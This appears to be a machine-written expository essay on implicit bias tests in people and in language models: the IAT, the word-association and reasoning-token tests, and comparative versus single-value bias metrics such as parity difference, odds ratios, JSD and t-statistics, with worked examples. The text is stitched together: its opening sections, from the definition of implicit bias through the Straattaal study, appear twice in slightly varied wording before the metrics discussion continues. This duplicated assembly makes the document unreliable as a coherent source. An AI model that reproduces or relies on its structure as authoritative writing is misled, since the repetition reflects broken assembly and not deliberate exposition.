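# Comparative and single-valued measures of implicit bias in language models

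## Implicit bias and how it is tested in people and in language models

Implicit bias is an association between a social group and a trait or judgement that researchers infer from behaviour rather than from answers to direct questions about the group. Explicit bias appears in those answers, as when someone agrees on a questionnaire that men make better scientists than women. The two often differ. Psychologists have studied the difference since the 1990s, mostly with a timed sorting task called the Implicit Association Test (IAT), and computer scientists have since adapted that task to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists score the IAT by comparing one group with another, and many researchers who test models likewise hold that a model's bias shows in comparisons between groups and hardly at all in a score for one group alone.

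Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz's *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (1998), which introduced the IAT, reports an experiment in which twenty-six White students at the University of Washington sorted names and words at a computer and then filled in questionnaires in private. On one questionnaire they rated Black and White people on scales between opposite adjectives, such as beautiful and ugly, and nineteen of them were neutral or favoured Black people. Yet all but one of those nineteen had sorted faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. The average difference for the whole group was 179 milliseconds. A second questionnaire, about feelings of warmth, did show a preference for White people, roughly half as strong as the one on the IAT. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged a rival explanation, that the students may have known the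 White names better.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first ran the language model GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, through existing bias tests. One test includes questions about people that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it a list of sixteen words, among them "joyful" and "agony", and told it to write "black" or "white" beside each. In the response they print, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. Some of that may come from uses of the two colour words that have nothing to do with people. But across the eight models in the study, the pattern was weaker but still present when African and Arab names replaced the colours.

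### The test as a participant meets it

Ratliff and Smith (2024) describe the age version of the test in *The Implicit Association Test*. Faces represent the two groups, old and young people, and words represent the two attributes, good and bad. There are only two keys, E and I, so each key stands for both one group and one attribute.

The participant first practises sorting faces alone, then words alone. Faces and words are then mixed, and the participant presses E for an old face or a good word and I for a young face or a bad word, as quickly and accurately as possible. Next, the keys for old and young faces are switched, and the participant practises the new arrangement, typically for twice as many trials as in the first practice, to weaken the habit already formed. Finally, faces and words are mixed again, now with young faces and good words on one key and old faces and bad words on the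 other.

The test does not ask participants for their opinions. Project Implicit (2025), the non-profit organisation that runs the test online, tells participants that they need not agree with a pairing to follow it. The score comes from the difference in average speed between the two mixed tasks. Someone who sorts faster when young faces share a key with good words gets a score in favour of the young, and someone who sorts faster under the other arrangement gets a score in favour of the old. General speed makes no obvious difference to the score. Project Implicit's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that there is no reason why a generally fast person should be faster for one pairing than for the other. The order of the pairings can affect the result. In the 1998 experiments, the effect tended to be larger when the easier pairing came first, and researchers now usually vary the order between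 participants.

By late 2023, visitors to Project Implicit's website had completed more than forty million of these tests. Ratliff and Smith report that about 67% of visitors had scores leaning towards White people over Black people.

Psychologists still disagree about what the difference in speed reveals. In 1995 Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience", and for years people used "implicit" and "unconscious" as synonyms. That reading has lost support because people can predict their own IAT scores, at least somewhat. Ratliff and Smith prefer to define "implicit" in terms of automaticity, especially responses that people do not intend and cannot easily override. The psychologist Jan De Houwer, whose view they discuss, defines the bias as the biased response itself, meaning behaviour influenced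 by group cues, rather than as a hidden mental state. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, lean towards an account from statistical learning. If two things occur together often enough in a person's surroundings, one brings the other to mind, whether or not the person believes they belong together. This account makes the comparison with language models seem more plausible, because they also learn from which words occur together.

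### Why asking a model directly reveals little

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It produces answers, stories, reference letters and hiring advice by predicting one token after another.

Human text is full of stereotypes, and a program that predicts such text well will pick some of them up. Developers therefore train their models a second time, which researchers call alignment training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the usual sequence, in which a model is pretrained on a large mix of data and then trained further to be an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls a constitution. In one common form of alignment training, people say which answers they prefer and the training makes similar answers more likely. Alignment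 training suppresses hate speech and overt stereotypes effectively, according to *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*.

This success makes it harder to measure bias by asking a model direct questions. A well-aligned chatbot asked whether men are better leaders will probably reject the premise. It might do so because it no longer associates men with leadership, or because it keeps the association but has learned how to answer such questions, and the reply doesn't show which. A biased answer would still be informative, and developers continue to check for bias this way. Anthropic's September 2026 card has a section on the same question-answering benchmark that GPT-4 did so well on.

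In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that alignment training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the underlying association in place, where it continues to influence decisions. Their most striking example is a 2024 experiment on dialect by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. Models that described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly were still more likely to assign lower-status jobs, convictions and death sentences to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English, even though the content of what the speakers said was identical. The experiment is strong evidence of a gap between a model's answers and its decisions, but weaker evidence about how alignment training produces that gap. To find that out, researchers would need copies of a model from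 successive stages of training, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to provide.

### What stands in for reaction time

A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, easy or hard, so researchers would learn almost nothing about its associations by timing its replies. They have had to measure something else.

The oldest substitute is the distance between word vectors. A model represents each word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. A researcher can calculate whether flower names lie closer to pleasant words than insect names do, and repeat the calculation with the names of men and women and words for career and family. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan did this in 2017 for ten associations, most of them from earlier IAT studies,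 and found the same pattern as in people. Researchers need access to the vectors to use this method, and companies often keep them private.

A second approach uses the probabilities a model assigns to words. The researcher writes a neutral sentence with a gap, such as "[blank] is a nurse", and compares the probability of a woman's name in the gap with that of a man's name. Lin and Li (2025) list several such templates in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*.

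When researchers cannot access even a model's probabilities, they can still examine the words it chooses in reply to a prompt. The black-and-white list above is an example, from what later researchers call the LLM Word Association Test. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) measures implicit bias with an IAT-style prompt and explicit bias by prompting the same model to reflect on the bias in its own responses, so that both measures concern the same groups.

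Of the four, decisions about people are the least like the original test, since they involve no key presses or word lists, and the closest to what people worry about. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write short profiles of a White and a Black job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post, which would be plainly harmful in real hiring.

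Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, came closest to measuring reaction time. They counted the tokens in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering. Each model got a rule (always sort men with career and women with family), then a name such as Steve, and had to say which category the name belonged in. In the other condition the rule was reversed. OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more reasoning tokens when the rule went against the usual association, and three other models showed the same tendency on most of the ten tests. On the tests about race and gender, the fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used more tokens when the rule matched the usual association. Its reasoning also contained the abbreviation "IAT" 1,672 times, so it had often recognized the task. The comparison with human reaction time is loose in other ways. The human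 test depends on answering quickly, but the models were not told to do so, and the o3-mini token counts came only in multiples of 64.

### The quarrel over the word "implicit"

All these substitutes are analogues of the human measure, and researchers disagree about whether "implicit" is the right word for them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues use the word, writing that newer models have "mirrored the human implicit–explicit divide". Lee and Lai object to the way most earlier work used it. They point out that word choices are the outcome of processing and do not measure how efficient the processing was, which is what the IAT is best suited to measure in people.

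Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk*, goes further and tells readers to treat the scores as explicit semantic associations. That seems right for Andric's own test, in which twenty-four models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under "other-interest" or "self-interest" and averaged 0.87 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Since "generous" roughly means willing to benefit others, one would expect a high score from any model competent in English.

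Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave the word-choice task to people in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal is an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Forty Dutch speakers saw six Straattaal words and their six standard equivalents, and for each word picked one of two names, one of them typical of someone with a migration background. The average score was 0.84, where 1 is perfectly stereotypical. In 100 of 160 runs, the participant matched every Straattaal word with the migrant name and every standard word with the other. In those runs, participants seem to have spotted the rule and applied it deliberately. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the task, in this design, indirectly measures explicit attitudes, and that for models the implicit–explicit distinction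 is mainly one of method. The participants' scores did not correlate significantly with the explicit ratings they gave afterwards, which seems at odds with the conclusion about explicit attitudes. But so many people scored at or near the maximum that there was little variation left to correlate, so I wouldn't treat this result as evidence either way.

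## Implicit bias and how it is tested in people and in language models

Implicit bias is an association between a social group and a trait or judgement that researchers infer from behaviour rather than from answers to direct questions about the group. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Explicit bias is expressed in answer to a direct question, as when someone agrees on a questionnaire that men make better scientists than women. The two often differ. Psychologists have studied the difference since the 1990s, mostly with a timed sorting task called the Implicit Association Test (IAT), and computer scientists have since adapted that task to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists score the IAT by comparing one group with another, and many researchers who test models hold that a model's bias also shows in contrasts between groups and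 hardly at all in a score for one group alone.

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz's *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (1998), which introduced the IAT, reports an experiment with 26 White students at the University of Washington. The students sorted names and words at a computer and then filled in questionnaires in private. On one questionnaire they rated Black and White people on scales between opposite adjectives, such as beautiful and ugly, and 19 of them came out neutral or favoured Black people. Yet all but one of those 19 had sorted faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. The average gap for the whole group was 179 milliseconds. A second questionnaire, about feelings of warmth, did show a preference for White people, roughly half as strong as the one on the IAT. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that the gap in sorting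 speed may instead have arisen because the students knew the White names better.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on existing bias tests. One of these includes questions about people that the accompanying text gives no basis for answering, and GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information 98% of the time. In a separate task, they told it to write "black" or "white" beside each of sixteen words, such as "joyful" and "agony". In the response printed in the paper, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. Some of this pattern may come from uses of "black" and "white" that have nothing to do with people. But across the eight models in the study, the pattern was weaker but still present when African and Arab names replaced the colours.

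### The test as a participant meets it

*The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) describes the age version of the test. This version has two groups, old and young people, shown as faces, and two attributes, good and bad, shown as words. It uses only two keys, E and I, so each key stands for one group and one attribute.

The participant first practises sorting faces alone, then words alone. Faces and words then appear in the same stream, and the participant presses E for an old face or a good word and I for a young face or a bad word, as quickly and accurately as possible. Next, the keys for old and young faces are swapped, and the participant practises the new arrangement, typically for twice as many trials as in the first practice, according to a guide from Project Implicit (2025), the non-profit organisation that runs the test online. Finally, faces and words are mixed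 again, with young faces and good words on one key and old faces and bad words on the other.

The test does not ask for opinions, and the same guide points out that participants can follow a pairing without agreeing with it. The score comes from the difference in average speed between the two mixed tasks. Someone who sorts faster when young faces share a key with good words gets a score in favour of the young, and someone who sorts faster under the other arrangement gets a score in favour of the old. Being fast in general makes no obvious difference to the score. Project Implicit's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that there is no reason why a generally fast person should be faster for one pairing than for the other. The order of the pairings can matter. In the 1998 experiments, the effect tended to be larger when the easier pairing came first, and researchers now usually vary the order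 between participants.

By late 2023, visitors to Project Implicit's website had completed more than forty million of these tests. Ratliff and Smith report that about 67% of visitors scored as favoring White people over Black people.

Psychologists still disagree about what the difference in speed reveals. In 1995 Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience", and for years people used "implicit" and "unconscious" as synonyms. That usage is now harder to defend, because people can predict their own IAT scores at least somewhat. Ratliff and Smith prefer to tie "implicit" to automaticity, especially to responses that people do not intend and cannot easily override. The psychologist Jan De Houwer, whose view they discuss, defines the bias as behaviour influenced by group cues, rather than as a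 hidden mental state. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, lean towards an account from statistical learning. If two things occur together often enough in a person's surroundings, one brings the other to mind, whether or not the person believes they belong together. This account makes the comparison with language models more plausible, because they also learn from which words occur together.

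### Why asking a model directly reveals little

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces answers, stories, reference letters and advice on whom to hire by predicting one token after another.

Human text is full of stereotypes, and a program that predicts such text well will pick some of them up, so developers train their models further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the usual sequence of pretraining on a large mix of data, then more training to make the model an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls a constitution. Researchers call this later stage alignment training. In one common form, people say which answers they prefer, and the training makes similar answers more likely. Alignment training effectively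 suppresses hate speech and overt stereotypes, according to *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*.

This success makes it harder to measure bias by asking a model directly. A well-aligned chatbot asked whether men are better leaders will probably reject the premise. It might do so because it has lost the association, or because it has kept the association and merely learned how to reply to questions of that kind, and we can't tell which from the reply. A good answer is therefore weak evidence that the association is gone. A bad answer would still be informative, and developers continue to check for one. Anthropic's September 2026 card has a section on the same question-answering benchmark that GPT-4 did so well on.

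Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that alignment training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place, where it continues to drive decisions. Their most striking evidence is a 2024 experiment on dialect by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. Models that described African Americans positively when asked directly were still more likely to assign low-status jobs, convictions and death sentences to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English, even though the content of what the speakers said was identical. The experiment is strong evidence of a gap between a model's answers and its decisions, but weaker evidence about how training produces that gap. To find that out, researchers would need copies of a model from successive stages of training,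 which Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to provide.

### What stands in for reaction time

A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, easy or hard. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing about its associations by timing its replies, and have had to measure something else.

The oldest substitute is the distance between word vectors. A model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. A researcher can calculate whether flower names lie closer to pleasant words than insect names do, and repeat the calculation with the names of men and women and words for career and family. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan did this in 2017 for ten associations, most from earlier IAT studies, and found the same pattern as in people.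 The method requires access to the vectors, which companies often keep private.

Another approach uses the probabilities a model assigns to words. The researcher writes a neutral sentence with a gap, such as "[blank] is a nurse", and compares the model's probabilities for a woman's name and a man's name there. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) lists several such templates.

When even a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can still examine the words it chooses in reply to a prompt. The black-and-white list above comes from one such test, which later researchers call the LLM Word Association Test. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) measures implicit bias with an IAT-style prompt and explicit bias by prompting the same model to reflect on the bias in its own responses, so that both measures concern the same groups.

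Of these tests, those that ask for decisions about people least resemble the original, but they are the closest to what people worry about. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write short profiles of a White and a Black job candidate, then choose which should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. It tended to choose the White candidate for the executive post.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) comes closest to measuring reaction time. It counts the tokens that reasoning models use in the intermediate steps they write before answering. Each model received a rule, such as always sorting men with career and women with family, and then had to pick the category for a name such as Steve. In the other condition, the rule was reversed. OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more reasoning tokens when the rule went against the usual association, and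 three other models showed the same tendency on most of the ten tests. The fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed the opposite pattern on the tests about race and gender. Its reasoning also contained the abbreviation "IAT" 1,672 times, so it had often identified the task. Token counts are an imperfect parallel to human reaction times for two other reasons. The models were not told to hurry, whereas the human test depends on quick answers, and the o3-mini counts came only in multiples of 64.

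### The quarrel over the word "implicit"

All these substitutes are analogues of the human measure, and researchers disagree about whether "implicit" is the right word for them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues use it and write that newer models have "mirrored the human implicit–explicit divide". Lee and Lai object to the way most earlier work used it. They point out that word choices are the outcome of processing and don't show how efficient the processing was, which is what the IAT captures best in people.

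Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk*, goes further and tells readers to treat the scores as explicit semantic associations. That seems right for Andric's own test, in which twenty-four models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under "other-interest" or "self-interest" and averaged 0.87 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Since "generous" roughly means willing to benefit others, any model that has learned English can be expected to score high.

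In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) tested the word-choice task on forty Dutch speakers. Straattaal is an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Participants saw six Straattaal words and their six standard equivalents, and for each word picked one of two names, one of them typical of someone with a migration background. The average score was 0.84, where 1 is perfectly stereotypical. In 100 of 160 runs, the participant matched every Straattaal word with the migrant name and every standard word with the other. This looks like people have spotted the rule and are deliberately applying it. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the task, in this design, measures explicit attitudes indirectly, and that for models the implicit–explicit distinction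 is mainly one of method. The participants' scores did not correlate significantly with the explicit ratings they gave afterwards, which seems to count against this conclusion. But so many people scored the maximum that there was little variation left to correlate, so the missing correlation is weak evidence either way.

Apsel and Jones provide a different kind of test. If a model had something like an automatic response that deliberation could correct, then switching its reasoning on should lower its score on the word-choice task. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, and OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored far below GPT-4.1, which does not. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed, so these results only partly support the analogy with humans. Apsel and Jones then tried words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside positive or negative ones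 ("restore" with peace and health, "cause" with damage and illness), and here reasoning brought no corresponding reduction. If reasoning curbed automatic associations in general, it should have curbed these as well. It seems likelier that reasoning gives the effects of alignment training another opportunity to shape the answer when the content is recognisably about stereotypes.

Many researchers take no position on whether a language model has anything like a human subconscious. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) treats association tests as a behavioural diagnostic for errors in content moderation, without assuming that the model has one. Bai and colleagues also say they do not intend to anthropomorphise. Used this way, "implicit" describes only how the researcher detected the association. That is enough for measurement, though readers who know the word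 from psychology will still take it to mean more.

### From outputs to a number

A bias metric is a rule that turns recorded outputs into a number, so that researchers can rank models or check whether a new version has improved. The choice of rule can change the result. Oldenhof and colleagues also had people and models rate Straattaal and Standard Dutch on attributes such as the age, ethnicity and social class of their speakers. When they compared the ratings for each variety separately, models agreed with people moderately to strongly, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.94. When they used the same ratings but subtracted one variety's from the other's and compared the differences, the correlations ranged from −0.54 to 0.71. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a bias metric should score one group or the contrast between two.

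## What "comparative" can mean, and the argument in premises

In their survey of research on implicit bias in language models, Lin and Li divide metrics into single-value ones, which score one group or one text, and comparison-value ones, which compare two or more groups. They think comparison-value metrics capture implicit bias better.

They make this point three times, in words that don't quite match. In the introduction they write that relative values better capture the effect of implicit bias on behaviour, and they cite nobody. In the part on word-association tests they write that relative questions detect implicit bias better than absolute questions do. When they come to the metrics, they write that relativity reflects bias better. For these last two claims they cite the same paper, a 2019 meta-analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues of how IAT scores relate to people's behaviour towards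 other groups. (One of the citations gives the year as 2018, but the reference list has only one paper by Kurdi.)

That is weak support for a general rule about metrics. It also has to support two different claims, because a researcher can ask a model a relative question but calculate a non-relative score, or do the reverse. Applying the meta-analysis's findings about human participants to a chatbot's toxicity score requires several more assumptions, which the formulas make easier to identify.

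### Scores for one text

Three of the single-value metrics come from classifiers, programs that rate a text. VADER, a set of rules written for social media posts, rates sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns a probability that the text is toxic. The regard classifier, which Sheng and colleagues built in 2019, rates how well or badly a text makes a person look. They prompted a language model with openings such as "The woman worked as", labelled the continuations by hand, and trained the classifier on them.

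Sentiment, toxicity and regard scores can disagree about the same sentence. "She was delighted with her new life as a burglar" might get 0.6 for sentiment and 0.02 for toxicity, but a negative rating for regard. Averaging any of these scores over a hundred texts about women describes those texts, but doesn't show whether texts about men would score higher or lower.

Other single-value metrics use a lexicon, a list of words with a score for each. In one of these, psychologists have rated the words on dimensions of meaning and emotion, and the score for a text is a weighted average:

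score = (sum of each word's squared rating, keeping its sign) / (sum of the ratings, ignoring their signs)

For a text with two listed words, rated 3 and −1, this gives (9 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 2. The plain average would be 1, so the formula gives extra weight to strongly rated words. Gender polarity works in a similar way, except that each word's rating comes from where its vector lies along a line from female to male. Gender polarity is hard to place in the taxonomy because the researcher scores a single text, but on a scale that already has one group at each end.

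### Scores that need two groups

Suppose a model screens 100 women and 100 men and recommends 30 of the women and 40 of the men for interview. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the two rates, 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. The impact ratio is one rate divided by the other, 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Lin and Li give 0.8 as the usual minimum for the ratio, so this model would fail. That threshold matches the US four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates across protected groups. New York City also requires auditors of certain hiring tools to report impact ratios. The difference and the ratio can lead to different verdicts. If the model had recommended 80 women and 90 men, the difference would still be 0.10, but the ratio would be 0.89 and the model would pass.

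A third fairness metric, equality of opportunity, makes the same comparison among qualified people only. If 60 of the women and 80 of the men were qualified, and the model recommended only qualified people, then it recommended half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men, and the gap falls from 0.10 to zero.

With more than two groups, researchers can subtract the lowest rate from the highest, as Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play twenty invented people from each group. Each persona chose alone between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. If 14 of the 20 personas in one group chose the medicine, 8 of 20 in another did, and the remaining groups fell in between, the difference would be 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

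The odds ratio suits texts. Sun and Peng (2021) used it in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married* to compare Wikipedia's descriptions of male and female celebrities, counting mentions of events such as weddings and elections. The odds of an event are its mentions divided by the mentions of all other events, and the ratio is the odds in men's sections divided by the odds in women's. If men's career sections mention marriage 10 times and other events 200 times, and women's mention marriage 30 times and other events 200 times, the odds are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ratio is one third. A ratio below 1 means the event is more typical of the women's sections. Lin and Li call the metric a ratio of probabilities, but their formula uses odds. A ratio of probabilities would be about 0.37 in this example.

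The co-occurrence ratio, which Lin and Li take from a 2023 paper by Dong and colleagues, uses a model's next-word probabilities. For each prompt, the researcher adds up the probabilities of female words ("she", "her") to get F and of male words to get M, then calculates F / (F + M) and averages the result over all prompts. A value of 0.5 means balance. After a prompt about a nurse, F might be 0.12 and M 0.03, which gives 0.8. After a prompt about an engineer, F might be 0.02 and M 0.08, which gives 0.2. The average is 0.5, so a model with two strong, opposite stereotypes scores as perfectly balanced. Looking at the ratio for each prompt as well would reveal both stereotypes.

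Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q, through their midpoint A:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, A) + ½ KL(Q, A), where A = (P + Q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(P, A) is the sum, over all words, of P's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to A's. If a model describes women as "kind" 80% of the time and "clever" 20% of the time, and men the other way round, the midpoint is 50% for each word. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Swapping the men and the women would give the same result, because the metric measures the size of the gap but not its direction.

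The last of the survey's formulas comes from Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, who had ChatGPT and another model write reference letters for men and women. They measured the share of sentences in each letter that were formal, positive or agentic, meaning about things like leading and taking initiative. Then they calculated a t-statistic:

t = (men's mean − women's mean) / √(men's variance / number of men's letters + women's variance / number of women's letters)

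Suppose that agentic sentences make up 60% of the average letter for a man and 55% of the average letter for a woman, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. With 100 letters for each, t is about 1.8, just short of the usual cut-off of about 2. With 400, t is about 3.5, although the letters are no more biased. The t-statistic therefore reflects both the size of the gap and how certain the researcher can be that it exists. Wan and colleagues write that a value below the significance threshold indicates bias. That is true of the test's p-value, but a t-statistic indicates a difference when it is far from zero.

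Researchers can compute a contrast from the same classifier that gives a single-value score. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a broader survey, includes two metrics that do this. Score parity is the absolute difference between the classifier's average scores for two groups. The other metric measures how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other group's full set of scores. If every text about women scores 0.5 for sentiment, and half the texts about men score 0 and half score 1, then score parity is zero but the distance is 0.5.

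### Concept, task and score

"Comparative" can describe what people mean by bias, the task a researcher gives the model, or the score the researcher calculates afterwards. Much of the disagreement about comparative measures seems to come from switching between these senses.

Implicit bias is often a comparative concept. Sun and Peng define gender bias as the "asymmetric association of events with females and males", and one of their examples shows why a second group matters. Wikipedia described the 1930 elopement of the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers under "Career" in her article and under "Personal Life" in his. Similarly, in Wan and colleagues' example, ChatGPT's letters called Kelly a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph a "natural leader". Kelly's letter seems favorable on its own, and the possible bias is apparent only when it is compared with Joseph's.

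Direct discrimination is a comparative concept in law. Under the European Union's racial equality directive (2000/43/EC), it occurs when someone treats one person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than they treat, have treated or would treat another in a comparable situation. This is narrower than asymmetry. Alexander and colleagues' personas showed an asymmetry in how often they chose medicine over a nurse, but neither choice is obviously worse, so it's hard to say who was treated less favourably. The requirement of a comparable situation also explains why researchers try to write prompts that differ only in the person's name or group. Otherwise, the gap between 30 and 40 recommendations might come from a difference in qualifications.

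The words "would treat" also allow a comparison with someone who doesn't exist. If a landlord writes in an email that he turned a family away because they are Roma, a court doesn't need to find a second family, because the email shows that he would have treated others better. So even if bias is comparative by definition, the evidence for it can come from one text about one group, and the definition alone doesn't determine which score to use.

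Some definitions of bias are not comparative either. Lin and Li first define bias broadly as a preconceived negative attitude or stereotype towards specific groups, and someone can have a negative attitude towards one group without any view of another. (The same directive counts harassment as discrimination without requiring a comparison.) For decisions, they use a standard much closer to the legal one, under which a model is biased if it treats one group less favourably than another in similar circumstances. Their preference for comparison-value metrics fits the second definition better than the first.

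A task is comparative, or a joint evaluation, when the model must compare or choose between members of two groups. In separate evaluation the model judges each person alone, even if the researcher compares the results later. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, give the example of a school that needs a maths teacher. In the joint version, the model picks Mary or James. In the separate version, it answers yes or no to whether the school should hire Mary and, in another prompt, whether the school should hire James. *MALIBU Benchmark* (2025) describes a test with both kinds of task. Judges first rate single responses for creativity, accuracy, efficiency and reliability. They then see two responses with the same content but different identities attached, rate both, and say which is better.

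A score is comparative when it describes a relation between groups. The label "single-value" is slightly misleading, since a difference of 0.10 is one number just as a toxicity score of 0.10 is. The toxicity score describes one set of texts, while the difference describes the gap between two. Zero, the score that people take to mean no bias, also has a different meaning for each. A difference of zero means that the groups came out equal, whereas a toxicity score of zero means that the texts weren't toxic, though they could still be condescending. Equality is also a limited standard. *Picturing Perceptions* (2026) criticizes existing measures for giving only a preference for one group over another, with no objective benchmark, so that researchers can't easily tell an accurate perception of real inequality from a distorted one.

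Task and score vary independently, and researchers have used all four combinations.

| | Score for one group or one set of answers | Contrast between groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | Sentiment, toxicity or regard of texts about one group; a rating of one response in *MALIBU Benchmark* | Wan and colleagues' t-statistic; Alexander and colleagues' parity difference; Marcuzzi and colleagues' Parity Gap on yes-or-no questions |
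| **Joint evaluation** | Share of neutral answers when Marcuzzi and colleagues allow one; share of "Unknown" answers in *ImplicitBBQ* | Marcuzzi and colleagues' Parity Gap on forced choices; the bias score in *ImplicitBBQ*; the test in which GPT-4 wrote "black" or "white" beside words |

The bottom left cell may seem odd, because the model compares two people but neither appears in the score. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people from different groups, produces such scores. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text, so the only correct reply is "Unknown". One metric is the share of "Unknown" replies to these questions. Another uses the remaining replies and runs from −1, if they all go against the stereotype, to 1, if they all go with it. It is then multiplied by the share of replies that aren't "Unknown". Suppose a model replies "Unknown" to 90 of 100 such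 questions and gives the stereotypical answer to 9 of the other 10. Its accuracy is 0.90, and its bias score is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8 before scaling and 0.08 after. Both final figures look reassuring, even though the model followed the stereotype in 9 of the 10 replies that weren't "Unknown".

Lin and Li recommend the bottom row when they write that relative questions detect bias better, and the right-hand column when they write that comparison-value metrics reflect it better. The IAT belongs in the bottom right cell because participants sort both groups in one task and the score is a difference. Good results from the IAT therefore can't show on their own whether the joint task or the difference score produced them.

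To find out, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. Marcuzzi and colleagues do this with their Parity Gap, which is the model's rate of favouring one target minus its rate of favouring the other, averaged over many questions. They apply it to both kinds of task. It runs from −1 to 1 in both, but the arithmetic differs slightly. Asked separately, a model might say yes to James 90% of the time and to Mary 85% of the time, for a gap of 0.05. Made to choose, it might pick James 75% of the time and Mary 25%, for a gap of 0.50. The model can say yes to both people in the separate task, but in the joint task picking James more often means picking Mary less often. A larger gap in the joint task is therefore not enough to show that the model had a hidden bias.

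### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument for contrasts over lone scores needs at least seven premises.

1. **The human measure is relative.** The IAT yields a score for one group as against another, and no separate score for either.
2. **Relative measures predict human behaviour better.** A relative score has to do better than a score for one group at predicting some criterion, meaning the behaviour that the score is supposed to predict, such as a hiring decision.
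3. **The same holds in language models.** Models have no reaction times and learn from text alone, so a finding about people might not carry over.
4. **Joint evaluation reveals bias, and does not create or hide it.** A model that has to choose between Mary and James must give an answer that it might never have given otherwise. It might also notice that it is being tested for bias and answer more carefully than usual.
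5. **Researchers can choose the reference group soundly.** The reference group is the one against which they compare another. If a model's score for Black applicants changed a great deal when the comparison moved from White to Asian applicants, someone would have to justify the choice.
6. **Researchers can measure the contrast reliably.** Both groups' scores contain some random error, and subtracting one from the other doesn't remove it.
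7. **Little is lost without lone scores.** If a model wrote equally abusive texts about two groups, the difference between them would be zero.

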